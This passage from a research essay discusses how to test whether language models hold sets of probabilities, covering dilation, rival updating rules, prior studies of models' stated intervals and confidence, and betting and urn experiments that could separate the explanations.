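| Maximum likelihood | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1/2 |
| Infra-Bayes, constant off-event payoff | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0, 1/3 or 1/2, for a payoff of 0, 1/2 or 1 |
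| Infra-Bayes, same ticket if the other report had come | 0.9 | 1/2 |

The point-valued Bayesian here treats green and amber as equally likely and assumes the clerk picks at random. A point-valued Bayesian who put the chance of green at 0.7 would answer 0.7 after "match" and 0.3 after "differ", still a single number each time. The second-order Bayesian spreads belief evenly over the possible chances for both the lamp and the clerk.

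The tile question can also test which updating rule a reasoner uses if the experimenter replaces the sentence about green and amber days with a statement that nobody knows how the tile and the lamp are related. Generalized Bayes then gives a range of 0 to 1, and maximum likelihood gives 0.5.

### A single distribution can widen too

The third row of the table shows the test's main difficulty. A second-order Bayesian has only one probability for the tile, 0.5, and keeps it after either report. But the prompt asks for a lowest and a highest number, and an obvious answer for this reasoner is the range where the unknown chance probably lies.

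The effect is clearest if the lamp's chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Before the report, the chance that the tile landed glazed side up is exactly 0.5, so the 95 percent range has no width. After "match", the tile is glazed side up if and only if the lamp is green, so the relevant chance is the lamp's, and the reasoner's 95 percent range for it is about [0.03, 0.98]. After "differ", the relevant chance is 1 minus the lamp's, which has the same range. The stated interval widens after either report, as it would for a credal set, even though the reasoner has used a single distribution and Bayes' rule throughout.

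This seems to conflict with the law of total variance. Variance measures how spread out a quantity is, and the law states that

variance of X = average variance of X after the observation + variance of the updated averages of X.

The last term can't be negative, so on average an observation can't increase a Bayesian's variance for X. Yet whichever report arrives, the variance of the tile's chance seems to rise from 0 to 1/12, which is the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

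The phrase "the chance that the tile landed glazed side up" refers to different quantities before and after the report. Before the report, it refers to the known 0.5. Afterward, it refers to the lamp's chance p if the report is "match", or to 1 − p if it is "differ". The law of total variance applies to one quantity at a time, and none of these quantities becomes more uncertain. The lamp's chance has a variance of 1/12 before and after the report, and so does the quantity that equals p if the report is "match" and 1 − p if it is "differ".

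The law also holds for the tile itself. If glazed counts as 1 and rough as 0, the variance is 1/4 both before and after the report. Before the report, all of it comes from the randomness of a fair throw. Afterward, 1/6 comes from randomness and 1/12 from not knowing p. A model that states a range for the unknown chance reveals only the part that comes from not knowing p.

The second-order Bayesian is a plausible rival. Lassiter (2020), in *Representing credal imprecision*, argues that hierarchical models, which put a single distribution over unknown chances, represent degrees of imprecision automatically and fit human psychology better than sets of probabilities do. Lassiter also calls dilation in sets "intuitively bizarre". If Lassiter is right about people, a language model trained on human writing might well have learned to reason the same way.

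More careful wording helps only a little. An experimenter could ask for "your own probability" instead of a range, and a second-order Bayesian who took this literally would say 0.5. But people don't separate uncertainty about a chance from having several probabilities in everyday language, and a model may not either. The prisoner question doesn't help, because a range of 0.04 to 0.50 is too close to generalized Bayes' 0 to 1/2 to distinguish the two when answers are noisy.

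### A credal set may not widen

The test can also fail in the other direction, by missing imprecise beliefs. Suleymanov's rule turns a set of distributions into a single distribution, and an infra-Bayesian who holds the same ticket after either report gives the tile a single number. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways someone with a credal set might avoid dilation: changing the updating rule, or allowing only sets that can't dilate. A model that did either would look like a point-valued Bayesian on the tile question.

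People seem to do something like this. Shishkin and Ortoleva's *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (2019) reports an experiment with the same structure as the tile question. Subjects priced a $20 bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each color. In another question, they saw a computer message stating the ball's color before they chose a color and named a price. The message was true or false depending on the color of a chip drawn from a bag, which held chips of two colors in unknown proportion. The chip corresponds to the lamp in the tile question.

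Suppose the chance of a truthful message could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A reasoner who conditions every distribution, follows the worst-case rule and cares only about expected money would cut the price from $10 to $4, whichever color the computer named.

Of the 89 subjects in the analysis, 35 had priced a bet on a known urn above one on an unknown urn, the pattern that led economists to credal sets. Among these 35, 57 percent did not change their price after the message, 31 percent lowered it and 11 percent raised it. Random error in the price for the known urn would have made price cuts look more common in this group, so it can't explain why there were so few. The 17 subjects who preferred unknown odds came closer to the theory. It predicts that they will raise their price, and 59 percent did.

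Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may ignore information that could only make a bet look worse, or that they may follow a dynamically consistent rule such as Hanany and Klibanoff's. Infra-Bayesian updating also keeps the price at $10 if the reasoner expects the same offer after either message and takes the off-event payoff from its best plan.

Thirty-five students are a small sample, but their results are a reason not to read too much into a score of zero. These subjects treated known and unknown urns differently, which no single distribution allows, yet most of them didn't dilate. A model that learned from such people could do the same.

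### How much widening is worth

A likelihood ratio quantifies these two problems. It is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither hypothesis, and a ratio of 20 would be strong evidence for the first.

Suppose a model passes the controls and dilates on the tile question, and that its answers have four possible explanations. The numbers in the second and third columns are assumptions, used only to illustrate the calculation.

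| Explanation | Probability before the test (assumed) | Chance of this result (assumed) | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a set of probabilities | 10% | 0.60 | 18% |
| Second-order Bayesian that states a range for the chance | 30% | 0.80 | 73% |
| Point-valued Bayesian | 30% | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| Interval follows the wording of the prompt | 30% | 0.05 | 4.5% |

The chance of this result under a set of probabilities is put at 0.60 because some set-valued reasoners use a rule that doesn't widen the interval. The average chance under the other three explanations is 0.30, so the likelihood ratio for a set of probabilities is 0.60/0.30 = 2, which raises its probability from 10 to 18 percent. Most of the gain in probability goes to the second-order Bayesian, because the likelihood ratio between a set of probabilities and the second-order Bayesian's single distribution is 0.60/0.80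 = 0.75, which slightly favors the single distribution.

The controls make dilation stronger evidence that a model holds a set of probabilities. Without them, a model whose intervals follow the wording might dilate 40 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.44, and the probability of a set would rise only to 14 percent. But the controls can't rule out a second-order Bayesian, who passes all of them.

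Changing the assumptions doesn't make dilation much stronger evidence of a set. Even if every set-valued reasoner were certain to dilate, observing dilation would raise the probability of a set only to 27 percent, and the likelihood ratio against the second-order Bayesian would be only 1.25. Failure to dilate would also be weak evidence. With the numbers in the table, it would lower the probability of a set from 10 to 6 percent.

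Asking the tile question in fifty different settings would not help either. It would give stronger evidence that the model widens its intervals, but a second-order Bayesian would also widen them in all fifty. The ratio can grow only if the experimenter also measures something on which the two reasoners differ.

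## What language models' stated intervals have been found to track

No published study appears to have tested a language model for dilation. Wada and Kato tested people for it, as did Shishkin and Ortoleva, but research on language models covers only parts of the procedure. Some researchers have asked models for probability intervals but gave them no dilating evidence. Others have given models new evidence but asked for a single probability, or checked how often a model's numerical range contains the right answer.

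The closest urn experiment on models doesn't involve updating either. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and the same bet on an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more consistently than people usually do. A reasoner with a credal set and the worst-case rule would make the same choice, but the result doesn't show how new evidence would change a model's interval.

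### Width and missing knowledge

Yang and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments. They used the interval prompt described earlier, with software that repeats the request until the lower probabilities sum to no more than 1.

The limit follows from the definition of a credal set. If exactly one answer on a list is correct, no distribution can give three answers probabilities of at least 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, because these sum to more than 1. The upper probabilities must also sum to at least 1, but the software doesn't check this, because the researchers' uncertainty score for a list of answers uses only the lower probabilities. A response that gave each of three answers a probability of 0.1 to 0.2 would therefore pass, although no distribution fits it if one of the three must be right.

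The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a letter puzzle to find out what affects the width of an interval. The model saw example words before and after a transformation, and had to apply the same rule to a new word. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. The researchers also put each output letter into lowercase at random, with probability p, so every word had several acceptable outputs and no number of examples could show which one would come up. They ignored case when marking the answers.

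In one experiment, the model always saw 80 examples while p rose from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty implied by its plain stated confidence rose roughly in proportion to p, but its interval-based uncertainty stayed roughly flat. In another, p stayed at 0.25 while the number of examples rose to 80. The model's error rate fell and its intervals narrowed along with it, but its plain confidence didn't improve. Each result combines 25 runs, from five sets of examples and five random seeds.

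The width therefore responded to the model's lack of knowledge, not to randomness that more knowledge couldn't remove. An interval from a credal set should behave this way, but so should a second-order Bayesian's range for an unknown chance. A model could also produce the second result just by stating narrower ranges when a prompt contains more examples. Giving the model eighty examples that follow no common rule would test this, because they should leave a reasoner about as uncertain as no examples would.

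Yang and colleagues then tested whether the intervals could identify wrong answers to ordinary questions. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two sets contain open-ended questions with a single correct answer.

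| Questions | GPT-5, intervals | GPT-5, plain confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, intervals | Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| MAQA, unambiguous | 0.771 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.689 |
| AmbigQA, unambiguous | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.713 | 0.669 |

The intervals helped by 0.04 to 0.05 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5, the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs of 200 questions each.

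The researchers also built intervals by asking the same model for a single probability five times and taking the smallest and largest answers as the endpoints. For GPT-5, these intervals detected errors slightly better than the stated ones on all three sets of questions, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro they did worse on all three. An interval can therefore be informative about errors even if it is built only from single probabilities.

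Their last experiment compared the answers a model chose on AmbigQA with the answers four decision rules would pick. The worst-case rule, which picks the answer with the highest lower probability, matched the model's choices most often. The rule that picks the answer with the highest upper probability matched them less often, as did two rules based on single probabilities.

Of their results, this one most strongly suggests set-valued belief, but it has another possible explanation. The single probabilities came from different prompts, so the interval prompt may just produce numbers that fit the model's choices better. The comparison also left out the midpoint of each interval. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 and another 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case rule and the midpoint both favor the first answer. A model with a single probability near each midpoint would then appear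 to follow the worst-case rule.

These experiments are evidence that the width of a stated interval contains information about what a model doesn't know. They are much weaker evidence that the model holds a credal set, because the method imposes the intervals and part of their coherence.

Repeating the request could also distort a dilation test, because it discards responses with high lower probabilities and tends to leave those with wider intervals. If a puzzling report made a model's first responses less coherent, this filtering alone could widen its intervals. An experimenter should record the first response in every conversation and count the incoherent ones separately.

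### Revising a single probability

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much a single sentence changes a model's stated probability. The model read a description of an everyday scene and gave the probability of a statement about it. In a separate conversation, it read the description with an extra sentence that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

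Across 15 model set-ups, adding a sentence moved the stated probability in the direction annotators had marked by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The average for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol was 25 points, but its probability moved the wrong way after 9 percent of the added sentences and didn't move after another 8 or 9 percent. When the same sentences began with "Someone said that", the average movement fell by 5 points and the share that moved the probability the wrong way rose to 12 percent. The annotators marked only directions, so the results can't show whether the probabilities moved too far or not far enough.

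In another version, the model gave five estimates of the probability and a weight for each. The weighted standard deviation measures their spread. Jhang examined this spread only after seeing the main results, but it is the closest published measurement of how evidence changes the width of a model's uncertainty.

| Model | Spread before the evidence (points) | Change after a stated fact | Hearsay compared with stated fact |
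|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 9.2 | −1.6 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.0 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.7 | −1.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | 15.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.6 | +1.2 | −1.0 |

The first three models narrowed their estimates after a stated fact, and narrowed them less after hearsay. If these models widened their intervals after a dilating report, it would be harder to dismiss the widening as a general reaction to new information, because they narrow their estimates after ordinary evidence. Some small models don't do this. Qwen3.5-4B became less precise after ordinary evidence, so a wider interval from it would mean little without a control that uses narrowing evidence. Five weighted estimates are also closer to a second-order distribution than to a credal set, and a model might respond differently if asked for two bounds.

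*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' revisions with Bayes' rule. It tested models that had only been pre-trained, and took their probabilities from the likelihood they assigned to pieces of text. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule, and Jhang reports a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size.

Stated probabilities follow Bayes' rule less closely. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked models for a prior, the likelihood of the evidence and an updated probability, then compared the updated probability with the one implied by the prior and likelihood. The models were broadly accurate, but their answers differed from the implied ones by a statistically significant amount, as people's did. EvolveCast, a 2025 study that Jhang describes, paired forecasting questions with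 news items and concluded that models tend to revise their forecasts too little.

Models are also sensitive to the order of the evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a defendant as arguments arrived in stages. Their conviction rates correlated moderately with the Bayesian predictions. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply, even with instructions to update as a Bayesian would.

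Such departures from Bayes' rule don't favor a credal set over a single distribution, because generalized Bayes is no more sensitive to order than Bayes' rule. A threshold rule like Kovach's can depend on how evidence is grouped, but order effects in a model could have many other causes, such as giving too much weight to the latest message.

The same study found that large models could reliably follow a non-Bayesian updating rule if the prompt described it. A model that has read about generalized Bayes might likewise follow it when a question resembles a textbook example, even if it updates differently on other questions. The test questions therefore shouldn't mention imprecise probability or name an updating rule.

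### Ranges that are too narrow

A range for a quantity is easier to check than a range for a probability, because the quantity has a true value. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several small models estimation questions from a science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give ranges, to the nearest power of ten, that would contain the answer with a stated probability. Their 99 percent ranges contained the answer only 65 percent of the time on average.

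They also built ranges for GPT-4o-mini from the next-token probabilities it assigned to possible answers, instead of asking it to write a range.

| Intended coverage | Actual coverage, written range | Actual coverage, range from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities reflected uncertainty that the written ranges left out. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons as if it had access to only part of its own distribution, without the extremes. They corrected the coverage by widening the ranges by an amount calculated from other questions with known answers.

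These models are small and now old, but *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found severe overconfidence when it asked several more recent models for 95 percent ranges for population statistics. Larger models did better, but more reasoning before the answer didn't always help.

A credal set has no stated success rate, so its coverage can't be checked in the same way. But if a model also states ranges that are too narrow when it reports probabilities, it could understate its dilation. It might answer 0.3 to 0.7 on the tile question when its credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The dilation score would still be positive, so the direction of the change would be more reliable than its size.

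The results also cast doubt on a simple test for a second-order Bayesian. Such a reasoner should give a narrower range for 50 percent coverage than for 95 percent, while the ends of a credal set don't depend on a coverage level. But in Epstein and colleagues' experiment, actual coverage hardly changed as the requested level rose from 90 to 99.8 percent. A model that ignores the requested level might have a credal set, or it might just be bad at writing ranges.

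### Cautious phrasing

A model could widen its interval because a cautious answer seems to suit an uncertain-sounding story. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, analyzed the hedging language of five commercial models and found that it depended heavily on the conversation and the subject. They also review research showing that people hedge more when the consequences are serious or when they are speaking to someone of higher status. A model could have learned these habits from human text.

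In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to a prompt raised the model's stated confidence in every case, but made it less closely related to the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. An irrelevant sentence could therefore hide dilation by narrowing an interval, as well as imitate it by widening one.

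The irrelevant-report control described earlier measures both effects. The version of the tile question with a lamp chance of 0.2 to 0.7 gives a more specific check. A reasoner with a credal set should give a different interval after each report, while a model that is only being cautious has no reason to. An experimenter could also raise the stakes, for example by making the tile decide who receives a scarce medicine. The interval should stay the same if it reflects probabilities alone.

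### Wording and response format

Studies appear to disagree about how much the wording of a question affects stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence models expressed in two formats correlated at only 0.126. But in *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across two wordings, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score of 0.913 when the confidence question was reworded.

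The size of the change probably explains much of this. The two prompts in *Look It Up* meant nearly the same thing, and both asked for a number from 0 to 1. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that answers were more stable when the scale or a few words changed than when the prompt introduced verbal expressions of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites other work in which stated confidence depends on the response scale and on whether the answer being rated is presented as the model's own or the user's.

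Even a high correlation wouldn't be enough for a dilation test. If a new wording made every interval 0.2 wider, the old and new widths would correlate perfectly. But an experimenter who used the old wording before the evidence and the new one after it would see widening on every question.

Small changes in format can greatly affect width. When Jhang asked for five estimates without weights, the spread of the estimates fell from 15 to 7 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 22 to 8 for GPT-4.1-mini. These drops are several times larger than any average effect of evidence in Jhang's main experiment.

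The wording of the request for bounds also matters. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers. The models' numbers varied most for "possible", averaging about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, likewise found that models often treat "possible" as expressing less uncertainty than people do. Words such as "plausible" and "defensible" in an interval prompt may vary as much in meaning from model to model, so two models with the same uncertainty could report intervals of different widths.

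The baseline and follow-up questions need identical wording, apart from the sentence that gives the report. The experimenter should repeat the comparison with other ways of asking for the interval, such as "lowest and highest probability you would accept" and "range you consider reasonable". The widths may differ between wordings, but if the model is dilating, the interval should still widen from baseline to follow-up under each one.

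### Variation between samples

When Jhang asked the models some of the questions twice, the two answers differed by an average of 2.3 points for gpt-6.1-sol, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.6 for Qwen3-8B. These differences are far smaller than the 40 points by which generalized Bayes moves each end of the interval on the tile question. But in the earlier example where an interval widens from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59, each end moves by only four points, and the smaller models' noise could hide or imitate that.

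Noise is a particular problem when the correct baseline is exactly 0.5, because an interval with no width can only get wider. Suppose a model ignores the inspector's report and answers "0.5 to 0.5" in 70 percent of conversations and "0.4 to 0.6" in the other 30 percent. If an experimenter asks each question once, the model will appear to dilate about 6 percent of the time, giving the precise answer before the report and the wider one after both "match" and "differ". If the experimenter instead asks each question in 21 conversations and takes the median of each endpoint, this will happen less than 0.1 percent of the time.

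A direct control is to run a second batch of baseline conversations and score them as if a report had arrived. Any dilation score they produce comes from sampling alone, so real dilation should give a clearly higher score.

### Calculation from a familiar puzzle

The training data of most large models probably includes White's coin argument, the replies to it, and many versions of the three prisoners problem, so a model may recognize the structure of the question and reproduce a published answer.

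Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, show that models' accuracy can depend heavily on how familiar a problem is. They gave eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, 50 standard probability exercises and 20 with counterintuitive answers. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones, where the best score was 0.84. In another comparison, models solved famous paradoxes almost perfectly in their usual form, but their performance fell by more than 20 percent when the researchers disguised the same problems.

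One problem resembled Monty Hall but had the opposite answer. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell apart from an ordinary one. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens a different door to reveal the ordinary sheep. The wanted sheep is now behind the contestant's door with probability 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered that the contestant should switch, as in Monty Hall.

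Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but better models may also be more likely to recognize a familiar puzzle in a new story. Avena and colleagues found that some of the stronger models explicitly did so. Changing the setting to lamps and ferries may therefore not be enough to hide the original puzzle.

Changing a puzzle's numbers exposes a model that only recites a memorized answer. The uneven ferry draw changes them in the prisoner question, and the lamp chance of 0.2 to 0.7 changes them in the coin question. These changes don't expose a model that recognizes the puzzle and works out the new answer from the numbers in the prompt.

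To test for that, the experimenter can leave out the numbers and let the model supply its own range, because Wasserman and Seidenfeld's result allows a dilation question to use almost any event about which a reasoner is imprecise. In one conversation, the experimenter asks for the lowest and highest probability that next year's Atlantic hurricane season will have more than 15 named storms. Suppose the model answers 0.3 to 0.6. In a separate conversation, the experimenter describes a fair coin toss, independent of the weather, and someone who will know both results and truthfully report whether they match, meaning heads with more than 15 storms, or tails with 15 or fewer.

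If the model applies generalized Bayes to its own uncertainty, its interval for heads should be 0.3 to 0.6 after a report of "match" and 0.4 to 0.7 after "differ". A model that recites the usual puzzle would more likely answer 0.5, or 0 to 1. The experimenter can repeat this with other events whose ranges extend on both sides of 0.5, and check whether the coin's interval follows the range the model gave for each event. If it does, the widening depends on the model's own estimates and not on numbers copied from the prompt. However, a second-order Bayesian that reports ranges for unknown chances would also pass.

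## Choices and learning that separate the rival explanations

A second-order Bayesian and a reasoner with a credal set can state the same interval but bet differently, because only the Bayesian averages the possible chances into one number.

### Bets on the coin and on Y

The fair coin is independent of event Y, whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. An experimenter sells a ticket that costs $0.45 and pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Before the witness's report, every reasoner buys it for an expected profit of $0.05. After either report, a generalized Bayes reasoner who follows the worst-case rule values the ticket at $0.10 and declines it.

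A second-order Bayesian whose weights are symmetric around 0.5 buys the ticket after either report. Other single distributions can lead to one refusal. For example, someone who gives Y a probability of 0.7 values the ticket at $0.70 after "agree" but only $0.30 after "disagree". No single distribution can lead to two refusals, because the probabilities of heads after the two reports, p and 1 − p, sum to 1 and can't both be below 0.45. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know what the reasoner thinks about Y. Risk aversion doesn't change this, since a single-distribution reasoner who bought the ticket at even odds will buy it again when the odds are at least as good.

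An infra-Bayesian reasoner who keeps to its best plan buys after both reports, but so does a reasoner with a credal set who ignores the report. A bet on Y itself, before any report, separates both from the Bayesian. The experimenter sells a $1 ticket on Y for $0.45 and, in a separate conversation, a ticket on Y not happening for the same price. With a single distribution, at least one ticket is worth $0.50 or more, so the Bayesian buys at least one. With the credal set and the worst-case rule, each is worth $0.10, so the reasoner declines both. The conversations have to be separate because the two tickets together cost $0.90 and always pay $1.

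To tell the plan-keeper from the reasoner who ignores reports, the experimenter can announce that the heads ticket will be on sale only if the witness says "agree". Under this condition, the plan to buy has a worst-case value of 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.45), a loss of about $0.18, so the plan-keeper declines. The reasoner who ignores reports still buys. In a second version, the ticket is on sale only if the witness says "disagree".

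| Reasoner | Heads, before the report | Heads, same offer after either report | Heads, offer after one report only | Y or not-Y, before the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order Bayesian, symmetric around 0.5 | Buys | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Generalized Bayes or maximum likelihood | Buys | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Infra-Bayes, keeping to its best plan | Buys | Buys | Declines | Declines |
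| Credal set, ignores the report | Buys | Buys | Buys | Declines |

The prompts have to state which offers follow the other report, because a plan-keeper's choice depends on it.

A margin of $0.05 is small, and models' choices are noisy. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner 2026) describes noisy choice with a softmax rule, under which the probability of taking an option rises smoothly with its expected utility, and a sensitivity parameter controls how steeply. If the sensitivity is 10 per dollar, a reasoner buys a ticket with an expected profit of $0.05 in 62 percent of conversations, and one with an expected loss of $0.35 in 3 percent. A noisy second-order Bayesian would then buy 62 percent of the time both before and after the report, while a noisy generalized Bayes reasoner would drop from 62 to 3 percent. The experimenter should therefore compare these rates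 rather than single choices.

Helzner also found in simulations that, at realistic sample sizes, choices under uncertainty reveal an agent's sensitivity well but its beliefs and utilities poorly, because a change in beliefs can offset a change in utilities. We would therefore probably learn little about a language model's probabilities by fitting a general model of choice to its bets. Testing it with offers on which the theories predict opposite choices seems more promising.

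### Paying not to know

I. J. Good's theorem says that free information can't lower a Bayesian's expected payoff. Let u(a) be the payoff from option a, and let the possible observations B form a partition. Then

sum over B of [ p(B) × max over a of E(u(a) given B) ] ≥ max over a of E(u(a)).

The left side is the expected payoff of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the expected payoff of choosing before it. The left side is never smaller, because the option that is best beforehand is still available after every observation, and always taking it gives exactly the right side. Switching to a better option after some observations can only raise the expected payoff. For the reasoner who gives Y a probability of 0.7, the witness's report raises the expected profit from $0.05 to $0.125, because it lets the reasoner buy the heads ticket only after "agree". The theorem assumes that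 the information changes neither the options nor their payoffs, and that the reasoner will update by Bayes' rule.

The generalized Bayes reasoner is the exception. If it can foresee its own choices, it would pay up to $0.05 to choose before the witness speaks, because choosing without the report guarantees an expected profit of $0.05, whereas after either report it will decline the heads ticket and earn nothing. Shishkin and Ortoleva prove a general version of this result for a bet at even odds. They show that a worst-case reasoner using either generalized Bayes or maximum likelihood gives a negative value to a message that may be true or false with unknown probability.

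Credal sets alone don't cause this. A reasoner that keeps to its plan can always plan to ignore a report, so receiving one can't lower the worst case of its best plan. Blackwell ranked information sources by their usefulness to Bayesians, and Bricet (2018) notes in *The price for instrumentally valuable information* that Li and Zhou extended this ranking to people who dislike unknown odds.

An experimenter could ask a model whether it would pay $0.03 to choose before the report arrives. A yes should be interpreted cautiously, given how people behaved in a similar experiment. Shishkin and Ortoleva let subjects choose between betting without the message and betting with it, for a prize up to $5 above or below the usual $20. Among subjects who preferred the known urn, 37 percent put a negative value on the message, as the theory predicts. But so did 43 percent of the subjects who were indifferent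 between the urns, though the theory predicts that they would value it at zero. Perhaps they disliked the extra complication. A model could also avoid complication, so the experimenter should also offer to withhold the irrelevant report described earlier, which none of the agents being compared has a reason to avoid.

### Buying and selling prices

Prices give a finer measure than single offers. A reasoner's buying price for a ticket is the most it would pay, and its selling price is the least it would accept to issue the ticket and owe the prize. Before the report, both prices for the $1 heads ticket are $0.50. After either report, the worst-case reasoner with a credal set buys at $0.10 and sells at $0.90, while a second-order Bayesian who averages still buys and sells at the same price.

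In the selling question, the seller has to issue a new ticket. Someone who owns the heads ticket and follows the worst-case rule values it at $0.10, so they would sell it for anything more than that. Asking about selling an owned ticket therefore gives the same price as asking about buying one.

Some second-order reasoners also have a gap between the prices, because they dislike bets whose expected payoff varies a lot from one chance to another. One standard formula for the value of a bet is

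−(1/k) × ln( average of exp(−k × expected payoff at chance p) ),

where the average uses the second-order weights and k measures the dislike of variation. With equal weights on chances from 0.1 to 0.9, such a reasoner buys the $0.45 heads ticket before the report and declines it after both reports if k is above about 1.9 per dollar. That is the generalized Bayes row of the table above, without a credal set.

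Changing the ticket size separates the two explanations. The table gives buying and selling prices per dollar of prize after either report, with k set at 5.

| Ticket pays | Credal set, worst-case rule | Second-order, averages | Second-order, dislikes variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| $1 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.38 and 0.62 |
| $10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.17 and 0.83 |

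For small tickets, the second-order reasoner's gap almost disappears, but the credal set's gap stays the same.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, call these two kinds of preference "kinked" and "smooth". They analyzed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two with unknown probabilities that summed to 2/3. Someone with kinked preferences holds equal amounts of the two uncertain assets over a range of prices, while someone with smooth preferences does so only at isolated prices. A kinked model fitted 43 percent of the subjects better than a single even distribution did, and 45 percent worse. Dembo and colleagues couldn't test the smooth model directly, because their data don't separate dislike of uncertainty from the scale of utilities in that model. People seem to differ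 a good deal, so human text gives an AI model no single pattern to learn.

Stated prices from language models need a baseline. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models that reasoned before answering named lower prices for selling an everyday object than for buying it, the reverse of what people do. The paper suggests that training to be helpful makes models quote fair prices. The same habit could hide a real gap between buying and selling prices after the witness's report. An experimenter should compare the gap before and after the report, and check the stated prices against plain offers to buy or decline.

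### Known and unknown urns

Ellsberg's choice between urns is the best-studied choice of this kind in language models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. In a single prompt, the model chose an urn for a $20 bet on red and then an urn for a $20 bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times, and they always chose the known urn for both colors. The data are from 2024, and newer models may differ.

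The urn experiment in *Sparks of Rationality* used smaller open models and offered bets only on red. A single distribution that gives red a probability below 0.5 would explain those choices, so the design can't show a conflict between bets on the two colors. One model that seemed indifferent between the urns was following the order in which the prompt listed them. Helzner also gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bets on urns of this type, but the analysis assumes that each model has a single distribution, so it doesn't test whether they avoid unknown odds.

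A model could pick the known urn every time for several reasons other than having a credal set. The simplest is that it breaks ties toward the familiar option. A Bayesian who gives red a probability of exactly 0.5 in both urns is indifferent between them, and Bini and colleagues didn't let the models report indifference. Raising the unknown urn's prize from $20 to $21 removes the tie. Any single distribution then favors the unknown urn for at least one color, because red and black can't both have a probability below 10/21. Raising the prize further also measures the width of the set. If the set's probabilities for red in the unknown urn run from 0.4 to 0.6, a model that judges each bet by its worst case switches to that urn once the prize passes $25.

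The example is also so famous that a model can repeat the choice described in decades of articles and textbooks without being uncertain about anything. Real people's choices are much less uniform. Only 39 percent of Shishkin and Ortoleva's subjects clearly preferred the known urn. In Wada and Kato's first study, 17 of 66 students priced the known urn higher, and 35 priced the unknown one higher. Models that choose the known urn in 400 answers out of 400 seem closer to the textbook account than to how people actually choose.

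Other preferences also lead people to avoid the unknown urn. In typical experiments, somebody knows what is in it, and it is sensible to avoid betting against someone who knows more. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* reports an experiment that removed this difference in knowledge but left the odds unknown, and its subjects preferred the unknown urn. A prompt for a model should therefore say that nobody knows the mix.

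A model might also avoid the unknown urn because it dislikes complicated bets. An experimenter can test for this with a third urn, whose mix is chosen by a fair draw from all 101 possibilities. The chance of red is then exactly 0.5, so a credal set gives no reason to avoid this urn. If the model avoids it as strongly as the unknown urn, unknown odds don't explain the choice.

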